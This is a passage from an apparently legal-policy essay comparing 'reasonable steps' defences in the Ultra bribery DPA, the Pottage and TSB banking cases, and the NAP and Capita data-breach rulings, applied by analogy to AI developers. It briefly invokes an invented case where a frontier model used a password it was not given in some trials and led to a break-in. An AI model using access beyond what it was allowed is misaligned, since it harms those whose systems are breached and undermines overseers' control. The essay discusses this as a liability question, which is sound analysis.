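Companies whose cooperation is exemplary throughout have received 50 per cent. Ultra fell short because it did not disclose the conduct in Oman until July 2022, late in its first negotiations with the SFO, although it had investigated that conduct internally in 2015. It told the SFO that the investigation had found no evidence of bribery. The SFO disagreed with that reading of the documents and withdrew from the talks. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*, the SFO returned only after significant changes to the company's ownership, structure and leadership.

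With a 50 per cent discount Ultra would have paid £9,166,500, so getting five percentage points less cost it about £917,000. With only the one-third reduction usual for a guilty plea, it would have paid about £12.2 million. Companies can use these sums to get some idea of what they would gain by reporting early and fully. Skansen's directors had no such guide. But the larger benefit for Ultra was avoiding a conviction, and that depended on the SFO's judgement.

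### A concession instead of a ruling

Ultra conceded that its procedures were inadequate, so the judge had to decide only whether the agreement was in the interests of justice and whether its terms were fair, reasonable and proportionate. Nobody argued in court that the agents policy was good enough for its time, or that the executive would have evaded any policy.

In its case for a DPA, the SFO counted the ineffectiveness of Ultra's old compliance programme as a reason to prosecute and the programme's existence as a reason not to. Hilliard gave particular weight to Ultra having become "effectively a different entity". Funds managed by the investment firm Advent had bought the group in 2022 and replaced its board and senior managers, and none of the employees associated with the misconduct remained.

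A DPA is therefore an odd source of standards. It contains the detail missing from the Skansen verdict, but the parties negotiated that detail. A company that wants to settle has little reason to dispute each criticism of its policies, and the agreement forbids Ultra to contradict the statement of facts in public. Other companies can learn from it what the SFO regards as a failing, but not whether a jury would have agreed, or how many of the failings Ultra could have had and still made out its defence. There are also few agreements to compare it with. The New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) describes this one as the first in five years.

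The repairs the SFO accepted are more useful, because they show what it thinks a better programme looks like. Ultra sharply reduced its use of agents and other intermediaries, and now requires its board and top lawyer to approve any new ones. It appointed a chief compliance officer who reports to the board, audited its controls on payments, and began training senior and higher-risk staff in person. A law firm reviewed the whole programme, and Ultra carried out every recommendation.

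Ultra must also report annually to the SFO for three years. If the SFO asks, Ultra must hand over the recommendations from its risk assessments and explain which ones it is not following and why. This seems a sensible way to supervise a changing programme, because the company may reject a recommendation but has to put its reasons in writing before anything goes wrong.

However, the Serious Fraud Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026) provides that the new controls give Ultra no "automatic statutory defence" in a future case, and that no positive comment from the SFO on the annual reports counts as approval. If the SFO approved a programme, it would find it awkward to prosecute the company later for a failure the SFO had overlooked. As a result, Ultra can do everything the SFO asks and still not know whether its procedures are adequate.

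### How the SFO judges a compliance programme

In November 2025, five months before the Ultra hearing, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) set out its general approach in *SFO Guidance on Evaluating a Corporate Compliance Programme*. Under the guidance, prosecutors may need to assess a company's programme when deciding whether to prosecute, and whether to offer a DPA and on what terms. They may also need to assess it when judging whether a defence to a bribery or fraud charge would succeed, and for sentencing.

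Reforms made after an offence cannot establish the bribery defence, but they can count towards a deferred prosecution agreement, because the Serious Fraud Office also looks at the company's compliance programme when it reports the offence and when it signs the agreement. Ultra's reforms after 2022 could therefore help it to settle.

The SFO says it will look beyond a company's policies to how they "translate into conduct on the ground". It will ask whether a company that requires approvals also checks that people obtain them, for example through periodic audits. Ultra's bids policy required approvals, but the company evidently had no effective check on them. The SFO also accepts that isolated failures do not necessarily make procedures inadequate.

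When the Serious Fraud Office (SFO, 2025) published the guidance, its director of legal services, Matthew Wagstaff, said that effective compliance "is not a tick-box exercise". According to A&O Shearman's *UK SFO new corporate compliance guidance*, every company that the SFO had prosecuted or settled with for failing to prevent bribery had some policies, but staff sidestepped them or nobody enforced them. This pattern may partly reflect which cases become public, since outsiders seldom hear about procedures that persuade the SFO not to bring a case.

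The guidance does not list steps that would satisfy the SFO, and it says it has no "preordained answers". One law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *New UK SFO guidance on evaluating corporate compliance programmes*, calls this a missed opportunity and predicts that companies will keep relying on American and French guidance. The SFO refers readers to both. The American criteria are whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Ultra's index error was a failure of design, and the company secretary's unanswered question suggests a lack of authority.

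### The fraud offence and the trials to come

Ultra's case would probably have ended the same way if section 7 had used the word "reasonable", as the newer fraud offence does. A group of its size could not have argued that it was reasonable to have no procedures. The newer wording might have helped Ultra explain its limited control over a joint venture it only half owned, but not its failure to correct one number in its own policy.

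The official guidance on the two offences differs slightly more than the statutes do. The bribery guidance calls for a "periodic" risk assessment. Under the fraud guidance, the assessment should be "dynamic" and regularly reviewed, and companies should also learn from investigations, whistleblowers and the experience of their own sector. An out-of-date index would therefore be harder to defend under the fraud guidance.

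The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, is advisory, but courts will consider whether a company followed its principles. A company may depart from the suggested procedures if it can satisfy a court that its own were reasonable. Industry bodies may write more detailed guidance for their sectors, but it has no statutory force, and the Home Office's guidance prevails if the two conflict. An industry standard with the same status would help a court decide what was reasonable for an AI developer without binding the court.

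No court has yet applied the fraud defence. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins knew of no prosecutions or DPAs for the offence nearly a year after it came into force, and nobody appears to have announced a charge by early December 2026. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) cautions against reading this as a lack of interest, since large fraud investigations usually take years. The offence has already affected some companies' behaviour. It led Ultra, for example, to commission an outside review of its fraud risks.

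The defence may matter less where senior staff are involved. The 2023 Act also made it easier to convict a company of an economic crime itself when a senior manager commits the crime in that role, and having procedures is no defence to that charge. Clifford Chance reports further changes to corporate criminal liability, covering all offences, from 29 June 2026. If a divisional managing director arranged a bribe today, a prosecutor with evidence of it might therefore charge the company with bribery itself, without having to argue about its training records.

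Two pending prosecutions could put a prevention defence before a jury. In one, the SFO has charged United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent bribery. Mondaq's *SFO update 2025 so far* (2025) says that if the company contests the charge at trial, a jury will consider an SFO charge under section 7 for the first time. The CPS, not the SFO, prosecuted Skansen.

The other defendant is Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport. Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025) describes the case as the tax authority's first corporate prosecution for failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion. The case concerns an alleged fraud involving research tax credits, and six individuals also face charges. VinciWorks, a compliance-training company, gives 27 September 2027 as the provisional trial date.

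Bennett Verby may be the better guide to the fraud offence, because the defence to the tax offence also depends on whether procedures were "reasonable in all the circumstances". But either company could still plead guilty. If there is a trial, other companies would learn more from the judge's directions to the jury, or from an appeal against them, than from another unexplained verdict.

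## Pottage and TSB: reasonable steps by senior bankers

Unlike a jury, the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to decisions by Britain's financial regulators, gives reasons for its rulings. In April 2012 it ruled in favour of John Pottage, former chief executive of the UK wealth-management business of the Swiss bank UBS. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator at the time, had wanted to fine him £100,000 for failing to take reasonable steps to make the business comply with its rules.

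Unlike Skansen, Pottage did not bear the burden of proof. The breach was failing to take reasonable steps, so the FSA had to prove that he had not taken them.

### Ten months at UBS

Pottage took over in September 2006. He met risk and compliance staff, internal auditors and the chief operating officer, and accepted assurances that the business's risk management had no fundamental deficiencies, according to JD Supra. Problems then emerged, including an alleged payment fraud, breaches of client money rules, withholding tax mistakes and unauthorised trading. *Senior management responsibility*, an article from the compliance consultancy Comsure, describes him ordering a detailed investigation of each problem as it arose.

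In July 2007, ten months into the job, Pottage ordered a review of controls, risk reporting and governance across the whole business. The parties called this the "systematic overhaul". An independent audit firm later confirmed that the bank had corrected the problems with its controls.

The unauthorised trading was the most damaging of these problems. Employees on one desk had traded currencies and precious metals across 39 customer accounts, according to RPC's *FSA's insistence on senior management responsibility tested before the Tribunal* (2011). Nobody accused Pottage of taking part. In 2009 UBS accepted that its systems had been at fault and paid an £8 million fine, and the FSA then pursued Pottage personally. Pinsent Masons' *FSA "did not establish misconduct" from alleged CEO compliance failures, tribunal says* describes this as the regulator's first public attempt to penalise a senior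 manager for poor supervision rather than personal wrongdoing.

The FSA agreed that Pottage had responded to the problems, but thought he had responded too narrowly and too late. In its view he should have:

- made an adequate assessment of the business as soon as he became chief executive;
- checked the basis of the assurances he received instead of accepting them;
- monitored the business continuously, in a way that would have shown him what the separate problems had in common;
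- started the overhaul sooner.

At the hearing in December 2011, the FSA's lawyer argued that the client-money breach and the payment fraud should each have alerted Pottage, according to InvestmentNews' *UBS Wealth Management's U.K. chief failed to act on risk failures* (2011). The FSA also said its own supervisors had been voicing "increasing levels of concern" before he acted.

### A reasonable judgement, or the best one?

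The tribunal first found that the business had serious flaws. Law Gazette's *Financial services* lists weaknesses in how the business handled operational risk, serious deficiencies in the information reaching managers, and gaps in compliance monitoring. These findings were consistent with the fine on UBS, but they did not decide the case against Pottage. Under the FSA's code, a manager was in breach only if he was "personally culpable", and a failure in his part of the business did not establish that.

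The tribunal therefore looked at what had been apparent to Pottage at the time. It found too little evidence that he needed to "dig deeper" when he arrived, or that the later problems called for an overhaul as large as the one he eventually ordered. He had taken an active part in the risk and management committees, and nobody else in risk or compliance at UBS had suggested a wider review.

The tribunal asked whether waiting until July 2007 for the overhaul was "beyond the bounds of reasonableness". An earlier overhaul might have been better, but that was easy to conclude by the time of the hearing, when everyone knew the overhaul had been necessary. Comsure's *Upper Tribunal unanimously clears John Pottage of misconduct* quotes another version of the test, under which conduct is acceptable if it falls "within the range of reasonable responses".

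Suppose two competent chief executives received the same reports in early 2007. One ordered a full review, and the other investigated each problem separately. Both decisions could have been reasonable, even though the full review would have uncovered the flaws months earlier. A tribunal that judged the decisions only by their results would be holding the second chief executive to a standard that nobody could have identified at the time.

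This approach would help the frontier developer in the invented case, whose model used a password it had not been given in 2 of 500 trials. After the break-in, those 2 trials look like an obvious warning, but a court following Pottage would ask how a competent developer would have interpreted them before release, alongside the results of the other 498. The court might still find against the developer, because a model's unauthorised use of a password is a more specific warning of a break-in than a tax error is of unauthorised trading.

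The tribunal also considered how far a chief executive may rely on specialists. It said that if the risk and compliance experts had no material concerns, someone in Pottage's position would probably have "no or insufficient information on which to base his own challenge". Comsure sums up the duty as "trust but verify", and thinks that verifying may require no more than asking the specialists suitable questions. The tribunal thought that a risk expert in Pottage's position might have seen the flaws more clearly, so the same facts could have led to a different result for the head of risk.

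This reasoning risks leaving no individual clearly answerable for serious flaws in UBS's controls. A chief executive benefits if the specialists miss a problem, and the specialists may be able to say that nobody authorised them to look for it. According to JD Supra, the tribunal accepted that Pottage had no power to change how the business was governed or its risks managed, since those arrangements belonged to a larger banking group.

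The decision also depended heavily on its facts. According to the Law Gazette, the tribunal found that Pottage had identified the flaws and acted within a reasonable time, so it did not need to reject the principle of holding managers to account for poor supervision. City AM's *FSA loses case against senior UBS banker* reported that the FSA accepted the result but said it would continue to pursue senior managers. Before the ruling, managers in the City had complained that the regulator had never set out its demands clearly and was applying them retrospectively, according to The Independent's *UBS executive John Pottage challenges watchdog's £100,000 fine*.

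A warning from the regulator can change the outcome. In 2017 the tribunal upheld a fine and ban on Charles Palmer, the former chief executive of a group of financial-advice firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had taken over conduct regulation from the FSA, said his behaviour was worse because he had not addressed failings that the regulator had pointed out to him in 2010. That warning made it hard for him to argue that the failings were visible only in hindsight.

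### The reversed burden that Parliament withdrew

The year after Pottage's victory, a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It proposed assigning particular responsibilities to named people and, when a bank broke the rules, making the responsible manager prove that he or she had taken reasonable steps. Parliament enacted both proposals in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013.

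The senior managers regime began in March 2016. Every senior manager in a bank must have a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank must keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. Regulators also prescribe some responsibilities that a bank must assign to someone. The Bank of England explains that compliance with the rules on outsourcing is one of them. These requirements make it harder for a bank's managers to all say that a problem was someone else's responsibility.

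Sections 66A and 66B of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 set out when a manager is guilty of misconduct. Section 66A applies to cases brought by the FCA and section 66B to those brought by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. A regulator can show that the manager broke a conduct rule or was knowingly concerned in the bank's breach. It can also rely on what lawyers call the duty of responsibility, for which it must prove that:

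1. the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred;
3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

In the 2013 version, the regulator had to prove only the first two points. The manager was then guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator on the third. This was very close to a reasonable-steps defence, except that it applied to an individual rather than an organisation and led to a regulatory penalty rather than a conviction. In October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would move the burden of proof back to the regulator. Parliament did this in the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016, before any regulator had used the original version.

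The Treasury wanted to extend the regime from banks to almost every financial firm, including tens of thousands of small ones, and thought a reversed burden would be disproportionate for them. The reversed burden also raised a question of fairness, since a regulator could fine and publicly discredit a manager without proving that he or she did anything wrong. Labour objected that ministers were giving in to the banks before anyone had tried the rule. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, supported the change and thought it affected the process more than the substance.

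Pottage's case suggests that who carries the burden of proof could also affect the result. The tribunal found that his responses to the problems before July 2007 were reasonable, so he would probably have won on that issue under either rule. RPC's *Not so credible deterrence* emphasises this finding. But on his initial assessment of the business, the tribunal found only that there was insufficient evidence of a failure. If he had carried the burden, he would have needed enough evidence of those early meetings to show that he had asked the right questions.

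The best argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the defendant has the evidence, as Slabe says of AI companies, but that argument is weaker when the defendant is an individual. A manager who has left the firm no longer controls its emails, minutes and test results, and the firm may have settled its own case by accepting that its systems were poor, as UBS did. A legislature could therefore justifiably make an AI developer prove that it took reasonable steps, while requiring a regulator to prove the case against any of the developer's executives.

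Even after Pottage won, JD Supra advised senior managers to document the considerations behind important decisions, because doing so might spare them an investigation. Comsure suggested that minutes should record how long a committee spent discussing risk. Such minutes would show that the committee discussed risk, but not whether anyone asked a useful question.

The FCA explains how it judges a manager's steps in section 6.2 of its Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual. It considers what a competent manager would have done at that time and in that role, and says it will not apply standards with hindsight. The factors include:

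- the size and complexity of the business;
- what the manager knew, or should have known, about problems and about the regulator's concerns;
- whether the manager took reasonable care over the available information and reached a reasonable conclusion from it;
- whether the manager delegated to someone competent and then supervised that person;
- whether the manager assessed the controls on taking up the post, and challenged and corroborated information where appropriate.

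The last of these closely resembles the case that the FSA lost against Pottage. The tribunal found too little evidence that he fell short on this point, so the regulator could still expect the same of later managers and tell them in advance. The factors guide the FCA's own decisions, but the tribunal can still take a different view of what was reasonable.

In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed cutting the cost of the regime by requiring advance approval for fewer appointments and simplifying the checks on less senior staff. They did not propose returning the burden of proof to managers. The best-known tribunal decision of 2025 on a senior banker upheld the ban on Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, but it concerned a misleading letter to the regulator, not the quality of his supervision.

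### TSB's new computer system

In April 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. This was the first decision under the regime about a failure to take "reasonable steps", according to Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023). The PRA relied on a conduct rule rather than the duty of responsibility. The rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the part of the business they are responsible for complies with regulation, which is almost exactly what the FSA's code had required of Pottage.

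The facts below come from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023). TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid to take over TSB in 2015, intending to move it to a version of Sabadell's own system. TSB hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known as SABIS, to build, test and run the new platform. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, with which TSB had no direct contracts.

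Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain before joining TSB. At TSB he was responsible for designing and managing the migration, and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register named him as owner of the risk that the migration would make its systems unstable. He therefore could not have argued, as Pottage had, that the relevant arrangements were outside his authority.

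TSB planned to move nearly everything over a single weekend in November 2017. When it became clear that the platform would not be ready, Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move. The new plan contained 15 principles for reducing risk, mostly by testing properly, but it soon fell behind schedule too. In January 2018 TSB's risk team warned that an April launch would depart from three of the principles.

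TSB also had evidence about SABIS itself. The bank had already moved some services to the new platform, including its mobile app, cash machines and fast payments, and each had run into problems. An October 2017 report that Abarca helped write found that testing had missed some of the faults behind these incidents and that recovery had been too slow. The same month, a report to the board warned that TSB still could not assess its exposure to SABIS's subcontractors. SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not have enough visibility of the subcontractors.

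### The letter before launch

SABIS gave its formal assurance in a letter to Abarca on 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the move. It reported on tests of the platform's resilience and performance, and admitted that a few were unfinished. SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". It added that three of the four subcontractors it considered critical had confirmed in writing that their infrastructure was fit for purpose, and that it expected the fourth to do so.

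| Date in April 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | SABIS asks its critical subcontractors to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 | SABIS writes to Abarca, with three of the four confirmations in hand |
| 10 | The fourth confirmation arrives; TSB's board meets to consider giving up its fallback |
| 12 | TSB gives Lloyds formal notice, which ends the fallback |
| 17 | SABIS's outstanding tests finish; Abarca signs a statement that SABIS is ready |
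| 18 | The board considers a 972-page memorandum recommending the move |
| 20–22 | TSB moves to the new platform |

TSB's fallback was an option to have another company run a copy of the Lloyds system. The PRA described going back as "essentially impossible" once the data had moved.

All but one of the confirmations from SABIS and the critical subcontractors came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. SABIS did not pass the subcontractors' confirmations to TSB at the time, so Abarca relied on SABIS's description of them. The board's papers did not include the letter, only a paragraph in which Abarca reported that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready and added, without giving reasons, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

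The data moved successfully, but customers immediately had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and the failures affected all 550 branches. The PRA put the number of affected customers at 1.9 million, and TSB did not resolve all the problems until 10 December.

### The missing checks

The Prudential Regulation Authority described the letter and the confirmations as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations". A supplier that says it expects to pass a test has not given any evidence about the test. Abarca knew that some work was unfinished, so he had a specific reason to go back to SABIS before the board decided.

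It is fairly clear from the PRA's criticisms that it expected him to ask SABIS for an updated letter once the tests were complete, and to get further formal confirmation from the critical subcontractors. It also expected him to find out whether SABIS had examined the subcontractors' confirmations critically or merely collected them, and whether SABIS had robust ways of testing and monitoring their work. The PRA also criticised the omission of the letter from the board's papers.

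These checks would have taken days, but the PRA also expected SABIS's abilities to have been formally reassessed over the preceding months, given the problems with the services that had already moved. TSB never did this. In February 2018 SABIS was still developing its system for managing suppliers, and TSB eventually accepted the system as ready because SABIS had completed "sufficient tasks", with more to follow after the launch. TSB could not have learned from a letter from SABIS, however well worded, whether SABIS was able to judge its own readiness.

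Abarca could point to contracts that met the PRA's rules on outsourcing, but the PRA said that TSB's actual oversight had to "live up to the intent of the contract". It also did not matter that SABIS belonged to the same group. The PRA had fined TSB itself in December 2022 and blamed the bank's poor oversight on "undue reliance on SABIS as an intragroup provider". It had also published guidance that gave unmonitored outsourcing as an example of what it might hold a manager accountable for. This makes a hindsight objection harder to sustain than in Pottage's case.

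TSB's formal controls included committees at several levels, a grid of questions with the supporting evidence stored online, and more than 40 reports from outside consultants. Each executive committee member signed a statement that their department was ready. The statements were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. The letter was in the online store, so a director could in principle have asked for it, but none of these documents required anyone to compare its promises with the test results.

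### What the fine does and does not settle

The PRA calculated the fine as 15 per cent of Abarca's income of £777,356.86 for the 2017–18 tax year, rounded to £116,600. A 30 per cent discount for settling early reduced it to £81,620. The PRA made no finding that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly.

The PRA fined TSB £27 million, reduced to £18.9 million when the bank settled. A separate FCA penalty brought the total to £48.65 million, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

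Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The PRA said his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position, applying the same idea that had decided Pottage's case in his favour. At a hearing, Abarca could have argued that he had pushed for the earlier postponement, that TSB stayed in regular contact with SABIS and its critical subcontractors, and that SABIS finished the outstanding tests before the board's decision. He might have persuaded a tribunal that some managers would have gone ahead on that evidence.

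I think he would still have had a harder case than Pottage.

Pottage's specialists had told him nothing that called for a wider review, whereas Abarca knew about the unfinished tests, the earlier incidents and the gaps in SABIS's oversight of its suppliers. Abarca was also the most senior technology specialist in the bank, and the tribunal in Pottage's case had suggested that a specialist might be expected to notice more.

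It is less clear that the missing checks would have prevented the failure. The direct causes were mainly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA found that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not identify a fault that an updated letter would have revealed. It did not need to, because Abarca breached the conduct rule by failing to take reasonable steps.

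The timing of the checks matters too. An updated letter on 17 April could have led TSB to postpone the move, but it would have come five days after the bank gave up its fallback. A frontier developer faces a similar problem if it plans to publish a model's weights (the files that let anyone run a copy), because it cannot recall them. If an outside testing company writes that it expects the remaining safety tests to go well, the developer still needs the results before publication, and the people approving the release need to see the testers' own caveats.

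## NAP, Capita and Australian Clinical Labs: reasonable security after a data breach

TSB's platform failed by accident, whereas a data breach usually involves an outsider breaking in on purpose, and the organisation holding the data can fairly say it was a victim too. Data-protection law has therefore had to decide whether a successful attack shows that the organisation's security was too weak. A frontier developer would face the same question if a criminal got past a model's safeguards.

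### The security duty in the GDPR

The GDPR has applied in the EU since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after Brexit. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Three articles contain the security duty:

- Article 5 requires "appropriate security" for personal data and makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it complies.
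- Article 24 requires the controller to adopt measures that ensure compliance and enable it to demonstrate this, and to update them where necessary.
- Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to provide a level of security appropriate to the risk.

An organisation applying Article 32 must weigh the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of its data processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article mentions specific measures, such as encryption and regular security testing, but requires them only where appropriate, so a hospital and a tennis club can both comply with very different systems.

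An organisation can breach this duty before any data is stolen. The UK regulator dated one of Capita's failures from May 2018, almost five years before the attack. A person who suffers damage from an infringement can claim compensation under Article 82, but a controller is not liable if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

### Whether a breach proves a failure

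On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that attackers had hacked the country's National Revenue Agency (NAP). Data about millions of people had appeared online, according to *Cybercrime* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Many of those people sued. One of them, whom the courts call VB, claimed about €510 for the fear that somebody would misuse the data.

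A court in Sofia rejected the claim because hackers had caused the disclosure and VB had not proved that NAP's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (14 December 2023), the CJEU ruled that a breach is not enough by itself to show that a controller's measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, which means accepting that some risk will remain. It also allows the controller to demonstrate that it complied, which would be pointless if the breach alone proved that it had not.

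Suppose attackers break into two tax offices. The first had a software flaw that nobody knew about, and its staff cut the attackers off within minutes. The second had left a known flaw open for two years. Only the second has an obvious case to answer, and the evidence for that case dates from before the attack. The breach is still useful evidence because it shows which measure failed. If a user extracted instructions for a weapon from an AI model, a court following this approach would ask which safeguard had failed and what the developer knew about it.

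The CJEU also ruled that, in a claim for compensation, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. It based this on the duty to demonstrate compliance in Articles 5 and 24, and added that people would lose much of the benefit of their right to compensation if they had to prove the measures were inadequate. VB, for instance, had no way to inspect a tax agency's servers. Advocate General Pitruzzella, who advised the court in the case, had described the controller's liability as one for "presumed fault", according to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023).

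A controller needs to produce more than its policies to discharge this burden. The national court must identify the risks that the data processing created and decide whether the measures suited them. It must examine what the measures contained, how the controller applied them and what practical effect they had, as well as what the controller intended. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note on the ruling, describes this as a check of substance. Ultra's bids policy required forms that staff did not complete, so it would have been little help under this test.

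The Bulgarian court had also asked whether it needed an expert report. The CJEU replied that national courts may not treat such a report as always necessary or always sufficient. An inspection by an independent public authority might make one unnecessary, but it has to be recent because controllers have to keep their measures up to date. An AI developer would have the same difficulty relying on an outside audit if it had changed its model since.

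NAP could escape liability by proving that there was no causal link between any failure of its own and the damage, but not simply by showing that criminals had carried out the attack. This is more generous than the bribery defence, under which Skansen could not have succeeded merely by showing that better procedures would also have failed. A law on AI would have to choose between these approaches, and the choice would matter most where a determined attacker could have defeated even good safeguards.

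Finally, the court held that the fear of misuse can itself count as damage (Pingen, 2023, *ECJ*), which made the burden of proof more useful to claimants. A person whose data criminals have published may therefore have a claim without having lost money, although the national court must check that the fear is well founded.

The CJEU left it to the Bulgarian courts to decide whether NAP's security had been good enough. Its ruling on the burden of proof concerned compensation claims, so it does not settle who must prove what when a regulator imposes a fine. UK courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after Brexit.

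### Fifty-eight hours at Capita

Capita is a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees that runs services for government departments and businesses. Its subsidiary Capita Pension Solutions administers more than 600 pension schemes. In March 2023 attackers stole data about 6,656,037 people from the group. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, fined the parent company and the pensions subsidiary a total of £14 million. The times below come from the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025).

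| Time in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22nd, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious file |
| 22nd, 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22nd, 12:21 | The attacker logs in through a powerful administrator account |
| 23rd, 13:06 | Security software detects malware collecting passwords |
| 24th, 18:07 | Capita's security team isolates the computer |
| 29th, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying data out of the network |
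| 31st, 00:22 | The attacker starts deploying ransomware |
| 31st, 18:30 | Capita reports the breach to the ICO |

Capita aimed to respond to 95 per cent of high-priority alerts within an hour, but it took 58 hours and 7 minutes to isolate the compromised computer. By then the attacker no longer needed it.

Capita denied being idle for 58 hours, saying its software had stopped the malicious process automatically. The ICO replied that the process had run for long enough to install two more hacking tools, and that only a person could cut the computer off from the network. Capita's supplier advertised that analysts could do this "with a single click".

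The company also argued that the one-hour target was its own and that missing it broke no law or contract. It had set the target high to encourage better performance. This is a reasonable concern, because punishing companies for missing ambitious targets gives them a reason to set easy ones. A frontier developer would have the same incentive when deciding what to promise in its safety framework.

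The ICO dealt with this by comparing Capita's target response time with those published by 16 competing security services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. Capita's target was therefore ordinary for the industry. The exact figure also mattered little, because the ICO found that even a response within four hours would probably have contained the attack. In TSB's case, by contrast, the PRA did not identify a fault that the missing checks would have revealed.

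The records showed that the missed alert was part of a pattern. From November 2022 to March 2023, Capita's team met its target for between 19 and 29 per cent of high-priority alerts each month. Capita blamed an unusually large number of alerts. There were twice as many high-priority alerts in March as the average, but the team had done worse in December and January, when it had fewer to deal with.

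Capita often had only one analyst on each shift, whereas the ICO thought three would be typical for an organisation of its size. Senior managers knew the team was short of staff. They had received a proposal for more investment in September 2022 and included it in a wider security plan in January 2023, but the shortage remained when the attack happened. By early 2024 Capita had more than doubled its number of analysts, which the ICO took as evidence that the company could have afforded them sooner.

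In the invented case at the start, the developer's monitor worked, but nobody read the alert until Monday. Capita's case suggests a court would want to know how often this had happened before. The developer would find one unread alert much harder to defend if its own figures showed that staff usually missed their target.

### Test results that stayed in one part of the business

The attacker could move so far through the network because of a weakness that Capita's testers had already described. When administrators log on to a computer, they leave a scrambled version of their password in its memory, which an intruder who controls that computer can use to pose as them. Companies can prevent this by giving administrators separate accounts for different parts of the network, so that the most powerful accounts are never used on ordinary computers. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's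 adviser on computer security, had recommended this approach since February 2018.

Capita did not do this. It commissioned penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission, and the testers reported the weakness in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023, rating it a high risk in January. Capita fixed the problem identified in the January report on 22 March, the day the attack began, but had not yet fixed the one in the February report. The ICO could not establish exactly how the attacker obtained the administrator account, but thought this weakness was the most likely explanation.

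Capita carried out 139 penetration tests in about a year, but none on the systems the attacker reached, because those systems did not meet its criteria for testing. The criteria did not consider whether a system held sensitive information, such as health records or details of someone's religion. Eight of the nine affected business units held such information.

The ICO accepted that Capita could not test everything, but thought this made it more important to apply the lessons from one test elsewhere. Capita's own rules required staff to send every test report to a central security office, which was supposed to track the repairs. But the company told the ICO that "holistic analysis" of the reports was impossible because its business units operated separately.

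The number of tests therefore mattered less than what happened after the testers reported their findings. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its testers found a way to bypass one product's safeguards and nobody checked the other products built on the same model.

Capita conceded that its security had been inadequate, but disputed several findings and the size of the fine. It also said that fining the victim of a criminal attack was unfair. The ICO answered that the attack had succeeded because of Capita's own failures. This is consistent with the NAP ruling, since the evidence against Capita came mainly from its response times and test reports.

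The ICO also relied on repairs that Capita made after the attack. While restoring its systems, Capita introduced the first elements of separate administrator accounts, and the ICO concluded that nothing practical had prevented it from doing so earlier. This point was narrower than the one prosecutors made about Skansen's later policy, because the ICO treated the repair as evidence that the precaution had been possible, not as an admission. A law that stopped courts from treating repairs as admissions could still let them use repairs to show that a precaution had been possible.

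### How the fine fell to £14 million

In April 2025 the ICO proposed fining the two companies £45 million. Capita replied in June, and the ICO recalculated the fines in its October decision. For each company, it started with a percentage of the legal maximum, which depends on the group's £2.42 billion turnover, and then adjusted the result.

| Stage | Parent company | Pensions subsidiary | Total |
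|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal in April 2025 | £25,000,000 | £20,000,000 | £45,000,000 |
| Starting point in October (40% and 65% of the maximum) | £38,745,600 | £31,480,800 | £70,226,400 |
| After aggravating and mitigating factors | £32,933,760 | £25,184,640 | £58,118,400 |
| After a reduction for proportionality | £11,500,000 | £8,800,000 | £20,300,000 |
| After settlement | £8,000,000 | £6,000,000 | £14,000,000 |

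By far the largest reduction, about 65 per cent, was for proportionality. The ICO wanted to avoid punishing one group twice for the same failures. It also took account of Capita's low profit margins, its admission of liability and the possible effect on economic growth. None of these factors reflects how careful Capita had been before the attack.

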